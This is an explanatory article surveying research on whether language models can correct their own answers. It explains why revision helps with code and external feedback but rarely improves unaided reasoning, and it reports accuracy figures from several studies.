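# Why language models can repair their own code but rarely their own unaided reasoning

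## What does it mean for a model to reflect on its own answer?

Self-correction is a family of techniques in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reviews an answer it has already given and produces a revised one. The techniques attracted researchers in 2023 because they require no new training data or second system, only another request to the same model. They also resemble the way people check their own letters and sums. A model tends to improve a computer program when it reviews the program and receives the results of running it. But when it reviews its solution to an arithmetic problem or its answer to a factual question without any outside information, it often makes no improvement and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

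### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". The network in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller values for other words. The software then samples: it picks one word at random, with likelier words coming up more often, and adds the pick to the text. The network processes the longer text and returns a new set of probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

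A model answers a question in the same way, by continuing it with probable words. Answers are probable after questions because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. The model picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Experimenters can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable word.

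Suppose the user replies, "Are you sure? Check your answer." The network receives a longer text, consisting of the question, the first answer and the request to check, and continues it as it would any other text. This text includes the words of the first answer but not the probabilities behind them, so it doesn't record whether another figure was almost as probable as the one given. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the programmer normally sends the whole conversation again with each request, because the service does not store it, and that the earlier turns under the model's name need not have come from the model. A programmer could therefore insert someone else's solution as the first answer, and the model would review it in the same way.

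When a model reflects on its own answer, it reads that answer and writes more text, but it does not inspect the process that produced the answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the feedback as in effect an additional prompt, which may steer the model away from its best response to the original question. The case for trying reflection anyway is the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies as the basis for the simplest versions of the technique. For example, a crossword solver may need ten minutes to think of a word but only a second to see that it does not fit.

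### Answer, critique, revise

The standard procedure has three steps. The model first answers the question. It then receives the question and its answer, with an instruction to criticise the answer; one instruction that Huang and colleagues used ends, "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." Finally, it receives the critique as well and answers the original question again. One round therefore takes three requests to the model, and two rounds take five. Whatever judges the answer in the second step is called the critic, and in the basic version of the procedure it is the same model that wrote the answer.

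*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loop in which a single model writes an answer, critiques it and revises it, for up to four rounds. In the same month, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed a variant in which the model makes an attempt, receives a signal of success or failure, writes a short reflection on what went wrong and has that reflection in its context for the next attempt.

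A programming example from Madaan and colleagues shows the steps working well. The task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to N, and the model's first program adds them one at a time. In its critique, the model notes that this is slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the total directly. It then revises the program to use the formula.

Later experimenters have changed the steps to suit their tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) skip the separate critique for logic puzzles and word games and ask for a revision straight away. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) requires the model in some runs to reply with either KEEP and the old answer or CHANGE and a new one.

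### Where the critic's information comes from

In intrinsic self-correction, the model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information, as a student does when rereading an exam paper before handing it in. External feedback is information that the model did not produce itself, such as a search result, a comment from a person or a different model, or the error message of a program that crashed. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments because, as Stav and colleagues point out, an improvement that follows external feedback does not necessarily show that the model could have recognised the mistake alone.

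For factual questions, it also matters what the model could consult when it first answered. A model answers closed-book when it relies on what it learned in training, without documents, search or tools. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which gave models only the question to measure how much knowledge they store in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

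An oracle label is the known correct answer to a test question. Some experimenters use it during the procedure to check the model's answer and stop as soon as it is right. The model then cannot change a right answer to a wrong one, and it gets further tries only when it is wrong. Huang and colleagues object that this has little practical use, since someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model.

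Every round of reflection uses computation, so a fair experiment also has to compare reflection with other ways of using the same amount. The simplest alternative is resampling, which means drawing a fresh answer to the original question without showing the model its earlier one. A shopkeeper resamples by covering up the first total and adding the column again. Majority voting means drawing several independent answers and keeping the most common one. A shopkeeper who adds the column five times and gets £84 three times writes down £84. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. By drawing 40 answers to each question, without a critic, they raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a test of primary-school arithmetic word problems. They explain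 the gain by arguing that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree in their final answer more than faulty ones do.

A common outside check for programs is the software test, a few lines of code that run the program on a chosen input and compare its output with the correct one. A test for the adding program above might run it with N = 4 and require the result 10. The computer makes the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on what the program's author thinks of it. A pass covers only the inputs that the test tries, so a broken program that always returned 10 would pass this one.

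### Four outcomes and an equation

When a question has a definite answer, revision can leave a right answer right or make it wrong (a harmful flip), and it can leave a wrong answer wrong or make it right (a recovery). The usual measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but a change in accuracy shows only the difference between recoveries and harmful flips. Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, revise its answers to multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, although 12.75% of all answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% went from right to wrong.

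Two rates describe the process better. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision puts right, and the harmful-flip rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Zhang combines them in an identity:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harmful-flip rate

The first product is recoveries as a share of all questions, and the second is harmful flips as a share of all questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier stated the same relation in terms of final accuracy in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Final accuracy equals the initial accuracy times the share of right answers the model keeps, plus the initial share of errors times the recovery rate.

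Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, show the identity at work on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K.

| First answer | Revised answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 186 |
| Right | Wrong (harmful flip) | 44 |
| Wrong | Right (recovery) | 381 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 708 |

Revision more than doubled the model's accuracy, from 186 + 44 = 230 right answers (17.4%) to 186 + 381 = 567 (43.0%). The model corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) but changed 44 of its 230 right ones to wrong ones (19.1%). The identity gives 0.8256 × 0.3499 − 0.1744 × 0.1913 ≈ 0.255, a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. Zhang puts the statistical uncertainty at 22.9 to 28.4 points for the gain and 14.2% to 24.3% for the share of right answers lost.

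Much of the advantage here comes from the low starting accuracy, which left 1,089 wrong answers to recover and only 230 right ones to lose. Setting the identity to zero gives the break-even accuracy, which is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or about 65% for this run. Above that level, the same two rates would produce a loss. When Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, it started at 93.6%, well above its own break-even point. It made only 3.2% of its right answers wrong and recovered 23.9% of its wrong ones. The harmful flips lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and the recoveries raised it by 1.5, so accuracy fell to 92.1%.

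Llama's starting accuracy of 17.4% is oddly low. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 84.5% for the same model on GSM8K when the prompt contains eight worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning. The gap probably has more to do with how Zhang's run requested and read the answers than with the model's arithmetic. Some of Zhang's prompts request only a final answer. In the records that Zhang checked in detail, an answer that the scoring software could not read counted as wrong. Under that rule, a second pass that only puts the answer into the required form counts as a recovery. The counts illustrate the identity well, but they are no reason to expect a 25-point gain when the model works through each problem properly the first time. If the two rates stayed the same at a starting accuracy of 84.5%, revision would lower the model's accuracy by about 11 points, though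 the rates might well change too.

### Code and reasoning

Results from 2023 already showed larger gains on code than on mathematics. With the loop of Madaan and colleagues, the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, while its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Shinn and colleagues' version, which ran tests on each program, reached 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without the loop.

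Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona recalls in the Communications of the ACM article *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that people commonly believed models could correct their mistakes unaided. Huang and colleagues then found that accuracy on reasoning tests generally fell when the model had no oracle label to guide it. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback, but found no convincing demonstration that it works on general tasks when the only feedback is what the model writes for itself when prompted. The puzzle is why the same model, following the same three steps, can repair its programs but leave its reasoning no better, or even worse.

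## Does a second look make reasoning answers more accurate?

Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested intrinsic self-correction on three datasets where earlier researchers had reported large gains from it. They used 1,319 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, each with five options, and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one source. The models answered the HotpotQA questions without access to the sources, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference wording exactly.

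### The 2023 experiment

GPT-3.5 answered every question. GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets, which saved money. Both models answered, critiqued and revised for at most two rounds. One version of the experiment used oracle labels to determine when to stop, while the other let the model decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

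| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised, with oracle labels | Revised, no labels, round 1 | Revised, no labels, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
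| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with labels, but without them every score was lower after two rounds than at the start. On a question with five options, a program that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its errors in two extra attempts (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). GPT-3.5 corrected about 57% of its errors on CommonSenseQA, so the label and some guessing would have produced most of the rise from 75.8% to 89.7%.

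Huang and colleagues reproduce examples of GPT-3.5 reviewing a correct answer and replacing it with a wrong one. In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out $2.50 a day and $75 in all. It was then told, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." It again arrived at $2.50 a day, but multiplied by 15, the number of packs, instead of by 30, the number of days. It apologised for its mistake and gave $37.50. A CommonSenseQA question asks what could result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword. GPT-3.5 chose "puncture wound", the right option, then reasoned on review that fencers use blunted swords and switched to "competition".

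Review sometimes helped. In another problem, a host buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. GPT-3.5 initially subtracted the absent guests and also multiplied by 0.75, which accounted for the absences twice, but it corrected this on review. On GSM8K, though, it kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

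Some of the drops in the table come from small samples. GPT-4's fall on GSM8K from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 questions out of 200. Its fall on HotpotQA is six questions out of 100, a set so small that Huang and colleagues left it out of their analysis of changed answers. GPT-3.5's fall on CommonSenseQA is much larger, a net loss of about 460 questions in the first round.

They also ran GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, without labels and on 200 questions per set, to test whether a better instruction would make the method work. None of three feedback instructions raised either model above its first score. With the mildest, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4 Turbo ended one question below its first score on each set. With the same instruction, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K and from 64.0% to 43.0% on CommonSenseQA. The method clearly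 harmed Llama 2's accuracy, but the evidence for GPT-4 Turbo is closer to no gain than to harm.

### Why earlier reports had been positive

Huang and colleagues had to explain why other researchers had seen improvements, and they found three flaws in the earlier experiments.

Some earlier gains depended on using the answer key to decide when to stop revising. RCI, a method that Geunwoo Kim and two colleagues proposed in 2023, gained about 7 points on GSM8K and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, and Reflexion gained on HotpotQA. Both used the key to choose which responses to revise. Results without the key show how much damage using it this way had prevented.

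Another flaw was comparing methods that used different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Its inventors had reported clear gains over a single answer on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the whole test set with three copies of GPT-3.5 and compared debate with majority voting over the same number of responses. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and voting over three responses reached 82.5%. With six responses, one round of debate reached 83.2% and voting reached 85.3%. With nine, two rounds of debate reached 83.0% and voting reached 88.2%. Debate does beat a single answer, but so does any method that draws several answers and settles on a common one. Majority voting was more accurate for the same number of responses, and Huang and colleagues detected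 no added benefit from the critiques.

The remaining flaw was a first prompt that left out part of the task, so most of the apparent gain from self-correction came from giving the model its full instructions late. In one Self-Refine test, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't state that all the words had to appear, but the feedback prompt implied it by having the model list the missing ones. Coverage of the words rose from 44.0% to 67.0% over seven calls to the model. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the words, and a single call then covered 81.8% of them. Running the self-correction procedure on that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%.

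Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in 2024 and set two conditions for any claim that a model can correct itself. The correction can't use information that would be missing in practice, such as the right answer, and the first attempt must be the best the model can make with the resources it has when revising. Many experiments failed the second condition. Some researchers "detoxified" responses without having told the model to be harmless when it first answered. Others let the model search the web when revising but not when answering. For some tasks, Self-Refine's first prompts contained worked examples with wrong labels. Running a program after writing it meets the second condition, because a model can't easily use the interpreter before there is a program to run.

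These exclusions explain why Kamoi and colleagues reached a negative verdict on prompting alone, except where checking is unusually easy. They judged that training a model on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples, works. They attributed the failures to the critique rather than the revision, a distinction discussed in the next section. They also noted that most of the negative results came from very simple feedback prompts, so a better prompt might still work.

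### How much was the wording to blame?

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct reply to the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues objected that telling a model to "find problems" implies that there are some, and that a temperature above zero causes some answers to change at random. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 1.

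Randomness in the review can be especially harmful when a model judges its first answer before giving its reasons. GPT-3.5 tended to do this, so at a high temperature chance could decide whether it called the answer right, and its explanation then followed from that judgment. GPT-4 usually reasoned first. When Liu and colleagues kept the first answers fixed and raised only the temperature of the review, GPT-3.5 became less accurate and GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same.

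They then set the temperature to zero and compared prompts on six sets of questions. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 66.3% with the "find problems" wording, but was 76.0% with a neutral request to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer. Averaged over the six sets, the "find problems" wording lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama 3.1's from 73.8% to 62.1%. With the neutral wording, GPT-4 scored 89.7% and Llama 3.1 scored 74.8%, both slightly above their original accuracy.

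So a large part of the drop in accuracy in 2023 came from how the experimenters had worded the request for a review. With the wording fixed, the four main models gained only 0.6 to 1.1 points on average. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's improvement from 75.92% to 76.00% is one question, if Liu and colleagues used the same 1,221 questions. On GSM8K, it gained 0.3 points using three calls to the model. Huang and colleagues had gained 5.8 points on that test by taking a majority vote over three calls to an earlier release of GPT-3.5.

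Liu and colleagues recorded some larger gains. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. But the 3B version, less than a quarter of its size, scored 85.2% on its first attempt, so the larger model's first answers were probably failing for some reason other than weak arithmetic. Poor first answers leave easy errors for a review to fix, which is a version of the weak-prompt problem. Neutral wording doesn't explain everything in the earlier data either. Llama 2 ran at temperature zero with an instruction very close to the neutral one and still lost about 20 points.

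### Twenty-nine newer models

All of these models are now old. Zhang's test is the broadest recent one, covering 29 models whose weights anyone can download, including several reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The tasks were GSM8K, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of statements about correlations. Not every model was tested on every task, so there are 82 combinations of model and task. The counts below of scores that rose or stayed the same come from Zhang's full list of results.

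| Task | Combinations | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 14 | 3 |

Across the three tasks, accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations and rose in 38. In 45 of the 82, it changed by less than one percentage point. The evidence against revising is clearest on BoolQ, where the models already answered most questions correctly. The typical change there was a loss of about half a point, and the largest gain was 1.7 points.

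The large gains and losses in the list are both suspect. Devstral-2, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the required form. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the largest gain in the panel, rising from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause. Three unrelated runs on that task have exactly the same first score, 84.77%, most likely because each model gave the same answer to every question. If so, a model could gain 27 points just by answering "no" more often, without judging causal claims any better.

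On GSM8K, 18 of the 28 models began below 50%, including recent ones that can do primary-school arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% on its first answers here and 83.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The results were more hopeful for the ten models that began above 50%. Nine of them improved, and five distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points.

Zhang warns against reading too much into such figures. The 82 results came from different procedures: some models had to reply with KEEP or CHANGE, some gave a fresh answer directly, and some wrote out their reasoning before a short prompt extracted the answer. He could check the individual records for only two of the GSM8K runs. In one, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after, and no answer's correctness changed, but the software kept the old answer by default whenever the model did not clearly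 ask for a change. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, with 27 recoveries and 31 harmful flips, but 650 of its first chains of reasoning and 546 of its second ones were cut off at the 1,024-token limit.

That limit may also explain some of the other reasoning models' gains. A model that reaches it halfway through a problem can benefit from a second pass because it gets more room to work, whether or not it notices a mistake. Zhang does not establish how often this happened with the DeepSeek models. In his main results, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 36.1%, but in a separate run it fell from about 35.5% to 8.3%. He could not establish how the two runs were related. His results are good evidence that outcomes vary widely between models and procedures, but weak evidence about any one model.

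### People and models under the same protocol

If the models cannot improve these answers, perhaps nobody could without new information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having both people and models answer a question, then later showing them the question again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. In the main condition, the earlier answer was their own.

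The study used three tasks. MalAlgoQA has 709 mathematics items, each with an answer that may be wrong and four explanations, and the task is to pick the explanation that best supports the answer. TISER has 250 items that test reasoning about the order of events. The third task was to predict the score, from 1 to 10, given with each of 908 film reviews. The five models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The human participants were paid crowdworkers in India with at least a high-school education, about 10 to 15 per task.

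People improved on all three tasks, but no model did. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on MalAlgoQA and from 38.2% to 40.0% on TISER, and their squared error on the film scores fell from 2.43 to 2.00. The change in the models' accuracy on MalAlgoQA ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of half a point. Every model got worse on the film scores, and Claude's squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06.

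Tao and colleagues also compared reflection with resampling over ten runs, a control that most earlier experiments lacked. On both MalAlgoQA and TISER, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance for four of the five models. The exception both times was Claude, which lost 2 points on MalAlgoQA and gained 1.8 on TISER. Tao and colleagues write that there was no significant gain, but their results table includes this one. They interpret the overall pattern as "conditioned re-generation", meaning that the model produces another answer influenced by the old one. They attribute this to the absence of new information, an argument that a later section examines.

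An appendix extends the test to two newer OpenAI models, on MalAlgoQA only and with five runs each. GPT-5-mini's accuracy went from 96.8% to 96.4% after a second look, which is within the normal variation between runs. GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1%, a somewhat clearer drop. Oddly, the smaller model scored more than 12 points higher, which the appendix does not explain. Neither model improved with a second look, though two models on one task are not enough to settle whether the newest systems still have the problem.

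The human results are harder to interpret, partly because the resampling control covers only the models. A person who sees a question again may do better through practice or extra time, even if the earlier answer doesn't help. A model gets no such practice between requests. People also had more room to improve on two of the tasks. Their first film scores had a larger error than any model's, and even their revised scores were less accurate than the first attempts of four of the five models. The closest match is on MalAlgoQA, where people started at 83.0% and Claude at 82.9%. People gained 5 points there and Claude lost 1.4.

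The instructions also complicate the comparison, because they described the earlier answer as another annotator's and told the reviewer to agree or disagree with it. A crowdworker might recognise an answer as their own and remember how carefully they had reached it, but a model has no such memory to check the description against. When Tao and colleagues repeated the film task and told the models to revise an answer only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer answers, and their accuracy still fell, but by less. The comparison shows that the first answers contained mistakes that a reviewer could correct without outside help, at least with human memory and a little practice. It does not show that people and models differ in the ability to reflect itself.

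### When accuracy does rise

Positive results have continued to appear. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 correction methods across several models in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* and reported that self-correction improves accuracy, especially on hard questions. In their tests, Self-Refine added an average of 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH (competition problems) and 22.1 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

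The GPQA gain started from 18.6%, below the 25% that guessing would score on the test's usual four-option questions, so something other than hard science must have lowered the first score. On GSM8K, telling the model to reason step by step in its first answer raised accuracy by 5.5 points, slightly more than Self-Refine did. That instruction did not help on MATH, so the gain from a second look is harder to dismiss there, although each set contained only about 100 questions. The procedure mattered as much as the questions. Reflexion without outside tools lost between 10 and 19 points on five of the six question-answering sets, including 18.8 on GSM8K.

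Stav and colleagues found gains with newer models on puzzles that a model can check and on some reasoning-heavy questions. On a set of expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. The model changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because so few of its initial answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, gained at most 1.4 points on the two sets of hard reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with majority voting, so their results do not show whether revision was a good use of the extra calls.

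Models trained to reason at length still have difficulty improving their answers on a second look. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models five rounds to improve their answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields, and most models, including reasoning models, gained little. Reasoning models also check themselves within a single response, but *First Try Matters* (2025) found that in eight such models, most of this checking reaffirmed their first answer.

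A second look does raise accuracy for some models and tasks, so it is too strong to say that intrinsic self-correction never works on reasoning. "Unreliable" is fairer, because it is hard to know in advance whether a second look will help. Zhang wrote software to make that judgment. For each model and task, it chose between keeping every first answer, revising every answer, and using a learned rule that decided question by question from signs such as the model's confidence. Training the rule required questions with known answers. Even with this training data, the chosen policy scored lower than keeping every first answer in 10 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang calls the results exploratory.

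## Does the model fail to find the error or to fix it?

Researchers separate three abilities in a model: recognizing that an answer is wrong (detection), locating the faulty step, and producing a better answer (correction). Someone checking a café bill may notice that the total is too high for two coffees, find the line where the waiter charged for four, and still work out the new total wrongly. A model that can't detect its errors may need only a signal that something is wrong, but that signal adds little if the model already detects its errors and can't fix them.

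### Finding the faulty step

In an early experiment, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors separately from correcting them. It used 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, with almost perfect agreement. Five language models then had to name the first faulty step or state that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time, and PaLM 2, the only model judging its own solutions, was right about 25% of the time.

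To test whether PaLM 2 could fix mistakes, the researchers used the true location of each one. Their software cut the solution off just before the faulty step, had PaLM 2 write a different step and let it continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the software cut at a random place. Using the true location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. The test was narrower than ordinary revision, because PaLM 2 never saw the faulty step or any criticism of it.

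Newer models notice most errors even in difficult mathematics, but they still have trouble locating them. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians check 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems step by step, then asked language models to do the same. The scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed errors and false alarms. Based on its labels for individual steps, GPT-5 scored 89.5 for detecting whether a solution contained any error and 75.7 for locating the first one. When asked directly for the first faulty step, it scored 69.7. Weaker models did much worse because they accepted nearly every step.

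Locating an error is harder partly because an early mistake makes later steps wrong too, so a critic can see that something has gone wrong without knowing where it began. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar gap in models that use software tools. In its tests, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. Long tasks make the problem worse. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none could locate failures reliably. On software engineering tasks, two large open-weight models had less than 20% accuracy at naming the exact step where a run went wrong.

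Seeing a correct solution helps models find errors less than one might expect. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models students' wrong solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o found the first error in 54.5% of the primary-school problems, and in 63.6% when it could also see a correct solution. The correct solution often used a different method, so its steps didn't match the student's. Rewriting it to follow the student's method usually helped. A model's ability to solve a problem had little bearing on whether it found the student's error.

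### Noticing and fixing the same errors

A model can sometimes fix an answer by solving the problem again, without locating or even noticing the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured noticing and fixing on the same set of errors. Three models each answered 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, most of them selected for having several calculation steps or kinds of operation. Li kept the wrong answers and tested each model on its own errors in four ways. In the first test, the model had to judge whether the solution was correct. In the second, it had to check the solution and correct any mistakes. The third added a hint about which step was wrong, and the fourth allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

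| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors | Noticed | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint | Corrected over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Noticing an error did not predict fixing it. Claude noticed 15 of its errors but corrected 43, so at least 28 of its corrections were to solutions it had not identified as wrong in the other test. The wording of the requests may explain part of this. The correction request included an instruction to check each step, which encourages the model to work through the problem again. The detection request required the verdict before the explanation, which can lead the model to make a quick guess.

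GPT-3.5's high detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell wrong solutions from right ones, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The correction rates have the same limitation, since Li did not ask the models to revise any right answers and so could not count harmful flips from right to wrong. This matters most for the apparent benefit of repeated reflection, because the three-round results show how many errors the models could fix but not how many right answers they would have lost.

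Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with them and five without. The hints came from each model's own attempt to locate the error, and Li does not report how often they pointed to the right step. A wrong hint could easily mislead a model, so the result does not conflict with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models benefit from being told the error's true location.

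### Deeper errors or harder problems?

DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models but corrected the smallest share of its errors without a hint. Li's explanation, the "error depth" hypothesis, is that strong models rarely make arithmetic mistakes, so their errors tend to come from misreading the problem or reasoning about it wrongly. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal such errors. In Li's breakdown, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

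Claude fits this explanation poorly. Only 37% of its errors were calculation mistakes, yet it corrected slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did. The models also classified their own errors, which they may do badly. The sample may have been tiny too, since DeepSeek's percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) do not match any division of its 30 errors but do match four, three and two out of nine.

The difference in correction rates could instead come from which problems each model failed. DeepSeek failed on only 6% of the problems, and these were probably among the hardest in the set. GPT-3.5 failed on a third, including many that it could probably solve on another try. DeepSeek would then have a lower correction rate even if its errors were no deeper than GPT-3.5's. Any mistakes in the answer key would widen the gap, because they would make up a larger share of the stronger model's apparent errors.

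The difference is uncertain, because three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek up to GPT-3.5's rate. The pattern also doesn't appear in the larger comparison by Yang and colleagues, who tested 11 models on GSM8K. Llama 3 70B started at 90.7% accuracy and had a recovery rate of 48.1%, while DeepSeek's older 7B model started at 61.2% and had a rate of 5.6%. Models from the same family tended to behave alike. Both Llama 3 models revised their answers freely, while both Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their first ones.

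There is better evidence that strong models' errors are harder to notice. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. To compare errors fairly, they used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained obvious faults, such as self-contradictions, while the stronger models' tended to be consistent throughout.

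Selection is a weak explanation for this result, because the problems were the same and their difficulty did not consistently affect how often the judges caught wrong solutions. But Zhou and colleagues did not ask the models to fix the solutions. A problem that is hard the first time is likely to be hard the second time, so selection could still explain much of DeepSeek's low correction rate. A fairer test would have several models revise their errors on the same problems.

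### Telling the model that it is wrong

Another way to separate noticing an error from fixing it is to tell the model when its answer is wrong. Tao and colleagues, whose comparison with people found no reliable gain from a second look, also ran this test. They first measured how well five models noticed errors unaided by comparing how often each revised its wrong answers and its right ones. On MalAlgoQA, the multiple-choice mathematics task, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On the film scores, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6, so the models were poor at detecting which scores needed changing.

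Even with the ratios seen on MalAlgoQA, a model that can notice its errors may not become more accurate, because most of its answers were already right. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while switching at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three options makes it right only a third of the time. A model that starts at 80% and switches at random would have to change its wrong answers at 12 times the rate of its right ones to break even.

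Tao and colleagues then used oracle labels to tell each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct option. The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers. Their recovery rates varied much more:

| Model | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate when told the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
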